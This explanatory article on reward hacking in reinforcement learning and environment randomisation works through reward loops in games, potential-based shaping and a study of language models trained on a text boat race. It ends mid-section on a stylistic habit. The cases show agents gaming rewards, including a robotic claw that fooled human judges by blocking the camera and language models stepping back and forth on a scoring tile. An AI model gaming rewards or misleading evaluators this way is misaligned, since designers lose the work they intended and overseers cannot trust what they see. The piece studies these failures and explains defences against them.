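# Reward hacking through trivial repeated behaviours, and environment randomisation as a defence

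## Agents, rewards and environments: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number that the designers assign to what happens. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, controllers for robots and, more recently, large language models, which learn mathematics and coding partly in this way. The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so an agent sometimes learns to collect a great deal of it while doing little or none of the job. This well-known problem is called reward hacking, and the agent often does it by repeating one short manoeuvre. A common defence is environment randomisation, which means changing features of the training environment at random so that a trick fitted to one version stops earning reward in the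 next.

### States, actions and return

Training proceeds in time steps. At each step, the agent receives the current state, which is a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then gives the agent a reward and moves to a new state. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives a positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and a negative reward for breaking it. The state might consist of the positions of the mug and the robot's joints, and an action might be one command to the motors.

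The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In many practical problems, the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which contains less information than the full state.

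A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A policy can also ignore its observations. For example, a policy might hold the right-hand button whatever is on the screen, and training will reinforce this if it earns high reward.

An episode is one run through the environment, from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets. The record of states, actions and rewards along the way is a trajectory, τ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return of a trajectory as

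$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 3.7 to the return; at γ = 0.9 it adds less than a thousandth. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. The alternative, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to fix the number of steps.

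Since chance can enter both the environment and the policy, what counts is the expected return, or value, of a policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)]$$

Training searches for policies with higher J, but it need not find the best one. Skalse and colleagues assume only that the process tends to move towards policies with more reward. An exploit therefore only has to earn more reward than the policies the search has found so far, and a short repeated manoeuvre is easy to find.

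### Proxy reward and intended task

The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. The intended task is what the designers want done, whether or not the proxy measures it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes formal rewards as attempts to capture a designer's informal intent, and lists general reasons why they fail. One is that the designer can often measure only part of the goal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is that a measure may track success only until an agent optimises it hard. The amount of bleach an office robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

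Reward hacking, then, is earning high proxy reward without doing the intended task, as when a boat in a racing game circles for bonuses instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

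In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the pair is hackable. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true one.

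Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the comparison covers all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, a pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is trivial (it values all policies equally) or both rank the policies in the same order. Nearly every practical proxy is therefore hackable, which makes the definition coarse. A proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that hackability leaves open whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

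*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy differently, as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition suits repeated behaviours rather well, because points in a game correlate with progress in ordinary play but stop doing so once an agent does nothing but collect points.

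For language models, the proxy is often either a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human preferences, or a verifier, which is a program or model that checks an answer and issues the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiers such as unit tests and maths checkers are narrow, although they look objective. A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same reward for a sound derivation as for a correct guess with invented reasoning.

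### Three kinds of trivial repeated behaviour

Repetition can pay for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A reward loop is a cycle of actions that returns the agent to where it started and earns it reward each time. Because the reward function rewards repetition, a warehouse robot that earns a point for every box it shelves can take the same box down and shelve it again. Amodei and colleagues mention the same pattern in a cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up. Nothing in the environment is broken, and the warehouse robot may be very skilled at watching the box, correcting its grip and coping with obstacles.

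A fixed action sequence is a series of actions that doesn't depend on what the agent observes. The simplest example is holding down one button. Such a sequence works because the environment is always the same. An agent in a maze that never changes learns "left, left, right, straight on" and would get out just as well with its camera switched off. The reward may be faultless, since the designers reward leaving the maze and the agent does leave it. But they wanted an agent that can find its way, and the training score is the same whether or not it can.

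The remaining possibility is that the agent exploits a defect in the simulator or the grader. A simulated runner, for example, jams its foot into the floor at every stride, at an angle that makes the collision code throw it forward. Amodei and colleagues write that, to the agent, such a fault is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Dharna and colleagues likewise distinguish agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. For language models, the defect is usually in the grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which studies models that run code and edit files, defines reward hacking in general as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation.

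Real exploits can succeed for more than one of these reasons. If the warehouse boxes always stand in the same place, the robot can repeat its reward loop using a memorised sequence of actions.

### What environment randomisation varies

Environment randomisation changes features of the training environment at random, between episodes or within them. One particular version of the environment produced in this way is a draw. The usual formal model is the contextual Markov decision process, which adds one ingredient to the ordinary kind: a context c, such as a random seed or a list of physical constants, which the environment draws from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and holds fixed until the end. Training then aims at the average over draws,

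$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[J(\pi; c)\right]$$

where J(π; c) is the policy's expected return in the version of the environment that c specifies. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four components that the context can control: the starting state, the transition function (or dynamics), the observations and the reward function. The forms of randomisation in use fit into these as follows.

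| What varies | An example of a draw | Component affected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot begins in another corner of the room | Starting state |
| Execution of actions | The environment sometimes carries out a different action from the one chosen | Transition function |
| Physics | Lower friction, a heavier load | Transition function |
| Appearance | Other colours, another camera angle | Observations |
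| Layout | New walls and obstacles | Starting state |
| Task | A different door to reach | Reward function |
| Tests | New inputs on which a grader runs the agent's program | Reward function |

Layout appears under the starting state because a maze's walls are part of its state. *Explore-Go* (2024) likewise treats each of several popular benchmarks of generated levels as one environment with many starting points.

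Unlike the rest of the table, the execution of actions is randomised at every step rather than once per episode. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses a slip probability ε. With probability 1 − ε the environment responds to the chosen action, and otherwise it responds as if to an action picked at random. Another version, sticky actions, repeats the agent's previous action with a set probability instead of using the one just chosen. Physics normally stays fixed for the length of an episode. *HARBOR* (2026), a framework for automating robot training, sets each randomised term once per episode, for example by multiplying a physical property by a random factor or adding a random amount to it.

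Changing the task and changing the tests both alter the reward function, but they affect the gap between proxy and intention differently. A new task changes both what the designers want and what they reward, while new tests change only how the intended task is measured.

Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's physics or appearance so that a policy trained in it also works outside it, though some authors use the term for any training on situations drawn from a fixed distribution. Procedural generation means using an algorithm to produce levels or tasks from a random seed. Neither practice began mainly as a defence against exploits. According to Kirk and colleagues, domain randomisation is used because a wide enough range of simulated conditions makes it more likely that the real ones will be close to something the agent has encountered.

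The usual measure of success is the generalisation gap, which is the policy's average return on the training environments minus its average return on new ones. Kirk and colleagues warn that a gap of zero does not necessarily mean the policy has learned to perform well, because a policy that acts at random has one too. Reward hacking can also leave no gap, since both averages are calculated from proxy reward and an exploit may earn the same proxy reward in every environment.

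Any evaluation of randomisation therefore has to establish which of the three behaviours the randomisation removes (the reward loop, the fixed action sequence or the exploited defect) and whether the improvement holds in situations the agent did not meet in training.

### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

The answers depend on whether the fault lies in the reward or in what the agent learned from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish these two failures in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In specification gaming, the designers' specification is flawed. In goal misgeneralisation, the specification is correct, but the system competently pursues the wrong goal once circumstances change. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for entering the office whose number is on the parcel, and during training that office is always at the end of the corridor. In a new building, the robot passes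 the right door and goes to the end of the corridor. The reward was correct throughout training, but going to the end of the corridor earned it just as reliably as finding the number.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation using two reward functions. The agent trains on R, the intended objective. In a new environment it still acts capably but scores badly on R, because it appears to optimise some other reward R′, the behavioural objective. The definition applies only if the agent remains competent. A robot that gets stuck against a wall in a new building has also failed to generalise, but it is not pursuing a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues require only that one can view the agent's behaviour as solving some other task, so the definition does not assume that the network has desires.

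These terms are not always used this strictly. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. The two should be kept apart here because randomisation affects them differently. If the robot has learned to go to the end of the corridor, it loses reward when a randomly drawn layout puts the right office halfway along, and training can correct the behaviour. The reward function already specified the right goal, and the new layout only exposes the mistake. If the reward function rewards reshelving a box, moving the shelves does not reduce that reward.

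In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose training the agent in environments where the intended goal and the mistaken one call for different behaviour. They acknowledge that this method assumes a reliable reward signal in those environments, and that in practice the reward may be misspecified in exactly such corner cases.

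The reward loop is clearly reward hacking, because the reward itself is wrong. Exploiting a defect usually counts as reward hacking too, although the fault may be in the physics rather than the reward function. Rewarding an agent for moving forward can be sensible in a simulator that handles collisions properly. The fixed action sequence doesn't fit well as either reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. In the unchanging maze the agent earns a correct reward for a real escape, and in a new maze it walks into a wall because it lacks the capability to escape. Langosco and colleagues treat varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralisation because, without it, the algorithms tend to memorise simple action sequences. Variation that stops a memorised sequence from working therefore also helps the agent become competent enough to pursue a wrong goal.

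## How a reward function comes to pay for going in circles

Reward loops usually start with a sensible design decision: designers reward smaller events along the way, such as hitting a target, damaging an enemy or getting closer to a destination, as well as the outcome they want. They do this because that outcome often comes so late that an untrained agent almost never reaches it by accident, so the agent rarely gets that reward to learn from. In the video game *Pokémon Red*, for example, an agent may perform tens of thousands of actions before it defeats a gym leader and earns a badge, as Dharna and colleagues point out, and even then it is hard to work out which of those actions helped.

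A loop can form if the agent is rewarded every time an event happens and can make that event happen again. This can be possible because the environment restores what the agent has used up, or because the agent can undo its own progress. Designers can often spot both possibilities by reading the rules. But the loop only replaces the task if repeating it earns a higher return than finishing the task, which depends on the size and timing of all the rewards.

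### Targets, shields and animated flowers

The best-known reward loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players generally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. They score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and added the game to an internal benchmark for racing games.

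The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally. The score was only a proxy for racing well, and the agent never finished the race because it stayed in the lagoon.

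The loop depended on the course as much as on the scoring. If the targets had not reappeared, the lagoon would have paid only once. Dharna and colleagues think that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the designers had placed the targets slightly differently or left out the lagoon, and they conclude that designers have to examine the whole environment and not just the reward function. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about a course that nobody tested: OpenAI's post describes no run on an altered track. (Dharna and colleagues also present CoastRunners as an Atari game, whereas OpenAI worked with it through Universe, its own software for training agents.)

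Clark and Amodei propose several ways to fix the problem, but their post does not report a fix. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course. People could judge some of the agent's episodes, and Clark and Amodei suspect that very little feedback might have stopped the circling. Or a system could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish. They admit that this last approach could also go wrong, because a system that has mostly seen small penalties for leaving the road might underestimate the danger when the stakes are higher.

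People giving feedback would surely notice a boat going round in circles, but they can miss a failure that the camera doesn't show. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this with a later experiment in which people judged whether a robotic claw was holding an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

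In StarCraft II, a game of battles between armies, agents earned reward repeatedly by damaging enemy shields that grew back. Samvelyan and colleagues built a benchmark on the game in which separate agents control individual units and have to coordinate their attacks. The designers rewarded damage, measured as the hit points or shield points that enemy units lost. One of the game's races, the Protoss, regenerates its shields over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had the chance to eliminate Protoss units, they instead let the shields recover and then damaged them again, over and over. Keeping the enemy units alive let the agents collect more reward from them for as long as the battle lasted. The designers later patched the exploit.

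Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play Q\*bert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. They used evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a policy and moves it towards those that score well. One agent learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was close enough to follow it over the edge. It lost a life, but the points for the enemy's death earned it another, so it could repeat the jump. The game's scoring was working as its makers had built it. A separate exploit relied on an apparent bug: after completing the first level, the agent hopped about until the platforms began to blink and the score shot up.

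The reward can also come from the agent's own record of what it has encountered. Whidden (whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint) wanted his *Pokémon Red* agent to explore, so he rewarded it whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent left its starting room but then got stuck in a part of the first town with animated water, animated flowers and walking characters. Their changing combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so staying there was an easier way to get rewards than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the novelty threshold so that small animations no longer triggered the reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

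This case shows that adding variation can fail to prevent loops, because the reward function rewarded novelty and random variation in the scenery supplied it endlessly. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent that observed only whether flowers were present, and not their exact shape and colour, would have avoided this problem, although it might have found another source of novelty in those less detailed observations.

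Agents can still fall into loops when the environment is procedurally generated. In NetHack, which generates its dungeons this way, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

### What a loop is worth

A small example shows how a loop can beat a reward that looks much larger. Suppose that a loop takes 10 steps and pays 1 at the end of each lap. Finishing the task takes 100 steps, pays 10 and ends the episode. If the agent loops for ever, its return is a geometric series:

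$$\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 9.46. The return from finishing is 10 × γ^100, or about 3.66. Looping therefore earns more than two and a half times as much, although the payment for finishing is ten times the payment for a lap. For finishing to win, the bonus B would have to satisfy

$$B\,\gamma^{100} > \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

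which means that B would have to exceed about 25.8.

After each lap the agent is back where it started, and the returns from looping and leaving are the same as before. If looping has the higher return on the first lap, it does on every later lap too, so the optimal policy never leaves the loop.

It might seem that a different discount factor would solve the problem. The table gives the same calculation for four values of γ.

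| Discount factor γ | Return from looping for ever | Return from finishing (bonus of 10) | Bonus needed for finishing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.0003 | about 20,200 |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.06 | about 252 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 3.66 | about 25.8 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 9.05 | about 110 |

When γ is low, a reward 100 steps away hardly counts, while the first lap of the loop gives its reward after only 10 steps. When γ is close to 1, the finishing bonus keeps nearly all its value, but so do the rewards from hundreds of future laps. The required bonus is lowest, at 25.8, when γ^10 = 0.9, or γ is about 0.9895. A bonus of 10 is therefore too small at any discount factor in this environment.

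If the episode instead lasts a fixed number of steps and there is no discounting, looping earns 1 for every 10 steps and finishing earns 10. The two are equal at 100 steps, and looping earns more from 110 steps onwards. A designer could set the limit at 100, but then only an agent that already took the shortest route would finish, and a beginner would get no reward for coming close.

Another common remedy is to subtract a small penalty at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 10, a penalty of more than 0.16 per step makes finishing better than looping, because the looping agent keeps incurring it forever. At a penalty of 0.16, both have a return of about −6.4. But the penalty can create a new exploit. If the environment contains a quick way to end the episode, such as crashing the boat, an agent that crashes at once loses only 0.16 and does far better than one that finishes.

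These calculations concern the best policy, but training also tends to produce the loop, because a short lap is easier to find than a long route. Once the agent has earned reward from the lap a few times, training makes it more likely to take the same actions, and it spends less time in the places from which it could have found the finish.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

In most of the cases above, the repetition came from the game or the scenery. An agent can also create it by moving forwards and backwards, if the designers reward forward movement but forget to penalise backward movement.

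Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The task is hard because the agent has to learn both at once. At first, the agent earned reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and received reward for doing so.

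Suppose the reward is proportional to how much closer the bicycle gets to a distant goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and 60 metres farther away during the other half. A reward function that counts only gains therefore rewards 60 metres of progress per lap, even though the bicycle ends where it began.

Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route takes three moves and then the final one, for a total of −3 + 100 = 97. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three moves towards the goal, to help the agent learn the direction. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so a step forward and a step back give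 a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit. The direct route now totals 106, but after 107 such pairs of moves the agent has a higher total without getting any closer to the goal.

Designers can make the same mistake when they reward contact instead of distance. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball, because possession is important in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, so that it touched the ball as often as possible. The designers had meant the reward for contact to guide the robot towards playing well, but it could earn more reward by vibrating than by playing.

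### Hints that cancel around a loop

Ng and colleagues worked out when such hints are safe. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding an extra reward F to the original reward R in order to guide learning, so that the agent trains on R′ = R + F. Their solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

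Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. The potential usually measures how close the agent is to success. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back, so the bicycle would lose on the second half of the circle what it gained on the first.

In Klassen's line of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A forward move still gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now gives −1 − 3 = −4. A forward move followed by a backward move therefore loses 2, as it did before the hint was added. The agent still has an incentive to move towards the goal, but it no longer gains by going back and forth.

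To see why this works in general, add up the shaping rewards along a trajectory of three steps, discounting each one in the usual way:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every intermediate state cancels in this way, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, only the ends are left:

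$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The shaping rewards therefore add up to the same amount whether the agent goes to the goal, circles or stands still.

This holds even when standing still earns a positive shaping reward at every step. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so an agent 50 metres away has a potential of −50. With γ = 0.99, standing still earns 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 per step, and the discounted sum of those rewards over an infinite number of steps is 50. An agent that rides to the goal collects shaping rewards with the same discounted sum, and collects them sooner. Shaping therefore gives standing still no advantage over riding,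 and the original reward for reaching the goal determines which is better.

When an episode ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer disappears by itself. If the potential differs between possible end points, the agent can change its total by choosing where to stop. The usual solution is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. For problems without discounting, Klassen also lists the conditions that there is a final state from which the agent earns nothing more and that every policy eventually reaches it.

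Ng and colleagues' theorem states that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies: every policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R, and vice versa. The proof uses the function Q\*(s, a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q\* satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

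$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the expectation add γΦ(s′) once and take it away once:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

The expression R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaped reward R′. The whole line is therefore the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, and its solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a given state, so the best action stays the same.

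Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. If a policy's return is within a certain margin of the best possible under the shaped reward, it is within the same margin of the best possible under the original reward.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor may lead to suboptimal policies, unless one assumes something more about the environment. A careless bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has no guarantee of this without studying that environment. The paper traces some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward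 Learning* (2022) later extended the result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open, and a poor one can slow learning. In a maze, for example, using straight-line distance to the exit encourages the agent to enter dead ends that lead towards it. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state in the original problem. After shaping, the optimal value of every state would be zero, so the agent could learn from immediate rewards without looking far ahead. Nobody knows those values in advance, but Klassen suggests estimating them.

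Ng and colleagues' experiments do this in a square grid where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. Progress towards the goal should therefore average about 0.8 squares per step. This gives the potential

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

where distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves. The experiments compare Φ₀ and half of Φ₀ with no shaping at all. In a harder version, the agent has to pick up numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. For that to work, the designers had to enlarge the state so that it records which flags the agent already has. Otherwise two situations with different amounts of progress would count as the same state and would have to have the same potential.

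Some current benchmarks use a close relative of this method. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments, where an agent moves to a target and has hazards to avoid on the harder levels, part of the reward at each step is

$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta$$

where D is the distance to the goal and β is a constant. The agent earns reward for getting closer and loses it for moving away. Without discounting, this is exactly a potential-based reward with Φ = −βD, and a circle like the bicycle's adds up to zero. With discounting, it equals a potential-based reward minus a small charge of β(1 − γ)D at each step, which is highest when the agent is far from the goal. This charge could in principle change which policy is best, but it gives the agent a reason to approach the goal and no reason to ride around its starting point.

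### When the original reward pays for the loop

Potential-based shaping makes added hints safe, but it can't repair an original reward that already rewards looping. Shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. In the numerical example, looping had a return of 9.46 and finishing had a return of 3.66, a difference of 5.80. That difference remains 5.80 whatever potential the designer chooses, so looping remains the optimal policy.

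In CoastRunners, the main reward itself was wrong. The agent trained on the game's score, which consisted of points for hitting targets. Adding a potential-based shaping reward for progress around the course might have changed what the agent tried early in training, but circling in the lagoon would still have had a higher return than racing normally. In the bicycle task, the reward for reaching the goal was sound, and only the shaping reward was wrong.

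A designer could still use the idea by treating the targets only as hints. The potential could be the number of targets currently down. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then gain 1 when it knocked a target over and lose 1 when the target reappeared, so a lap of the lagoon would give no net reward. In the StarCraft case, the potential could be minus the enemy's total hit points and shield points. The agent would still be rewarded for damage, but it would lose the reward for each shield point that the enemy regained. Because hints of this form can't affect which policy is best, the designer also has to provide a separate reward for what matters, such as finishing the race or winning the battle.

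A designer who wants to keep the targets as real rewards can reward each one only once per episode. Repeating the loop then adds no reward, but the state has to record which targets the agent has already hit. Raising the bonus for finishing is less reliable, because the designer has to know which loop in the environment gives the most reward. A bonus of 30 is enough against a loop that gives a reward of 1 every 10 steps. If the agent finds another loop that gives 1 every 5 steps, looping is worth about 19.4 at γ = 0.99, and the bonus would have to be more than 53.

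## Repeated habits in language models

Language models can also learn to repeat something simple because it earns reward. A model that plays a game through text may step back and forth over the same scoring square, and a model that answers questions may give the same empty phrase every time. These habits are cruder than the ways models learn to exploit coding tests, so they are easier to compare with the boat in the lagoon. But repetition alone doesn't make a habit reward hacking. Judging each case requires knowing what the reward measured and how much of it the habit earned.

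### A boat race in text

In 2017, Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games for studying unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text so that language models could play them. Some of the games keep two scores, an observed proxy reward and a hidden reward that measures the intended task.

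One of these games, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent moves up, down, left or right around a circuit and earns reward for passing over arrow tiles in the intended direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile and back off. The reward has the same flaw as the bicycle's shaping reward, because stepping back doesn't cancel the reward already earned.

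Çağatan and Zhao first tested four large models without training them on the games. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and the last four steps, identified the agent's symbol, and listed its possible moves, but did not describe the goal or the reward.

In one episode, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, moved around the grid until step 36 and then oscillated between two cells. Its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation, but the model continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model that writes out long reasoning before each move, completed laps of the circuit.

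| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

These scores only weakly support Çağatan and Zhao's presentation of GPT-5-mini's loop as reward hacking. GPT-5-mini earned less than half as much observed reward as the model that completed laps, so its loop was not a good way to collect the proxy reward. The model also had no description of the reward to exploit. It may simply have failed to work out what to do and settled on stepping towards the nearest arrow.

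Two further tests support the same conclusion, although Çağatan and Zhao interpret them differently. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking did much better without the instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. They also gave GPT-5-mini more computation for each move, which raised its hidden reward from 12.66 to 21.2. They call these results comparable and take them as a sign that the loop is a stable tendency. However, an increase of two thirds suggests that the extra computation helped quite a lot, even if it left the model far behind.

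### What happens when models train on the reward

The evidence for reward hacking is much stronger when models train on the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on this reward using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs several episodes from the same starting point and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose three episodes earn 22 by looping and a fourth earns 10 by wandering. The average is 19, so the update makes looping more likely and wandering less likely.

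Before training, the four models' observed rewards in Boat Race were between about −24 and −36. Training on the observed reward taught all four to hack it by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile. In the 7-billion and 14-billion versions, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, although the 14-billion run stopped before it had fully converged. The hidden reward had started between −23 and −29, so training improved it, but completing laps would have given about 50.

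Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a failure of exploration. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they found the loop at once and never produced a full lap that training could reinforce. This is probably part of the explanation, but the scores suggest another. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.07 by completing laps, only about 2 points more than the smaller models earned by looping. If one of those models had completed a lap by chance, the difference in reward would have given GRPO little basis for favouring it. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it implies that better exploration might not have been enough. A reward that took points back when the agent retreated over an arrow would have made the loop worthless, as potential-based shaping does.

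Neither increasing the model's size nor adding an entropy bonus, which rewards more random word choice, removed the loop. A small bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

Çağatan and Zhao tried three other remedies on different grids, so the remedies' failure is only indirect evidence about Boat Race. In one grid, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. A prompt urging the model to explore made it try other routes at first, but it settled on the shortcut after finding it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference. A version of GRPO that compares individual actions as well as whole episodes led to the same behaviour.

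In another grid, step penalties had the side effect that the boat calculation predicted. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and it loses 1 point for every step. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. Çağatan and Zhao think that the models mistakenly treated the water as the goal, and that training reinforced the mistake because ending the episode quickly lost fewer points than wandering aimlessly. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run but not in others.

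### A reward for mentioning goblins

Habits of style can be harder to notice than loops because a single instance looks harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

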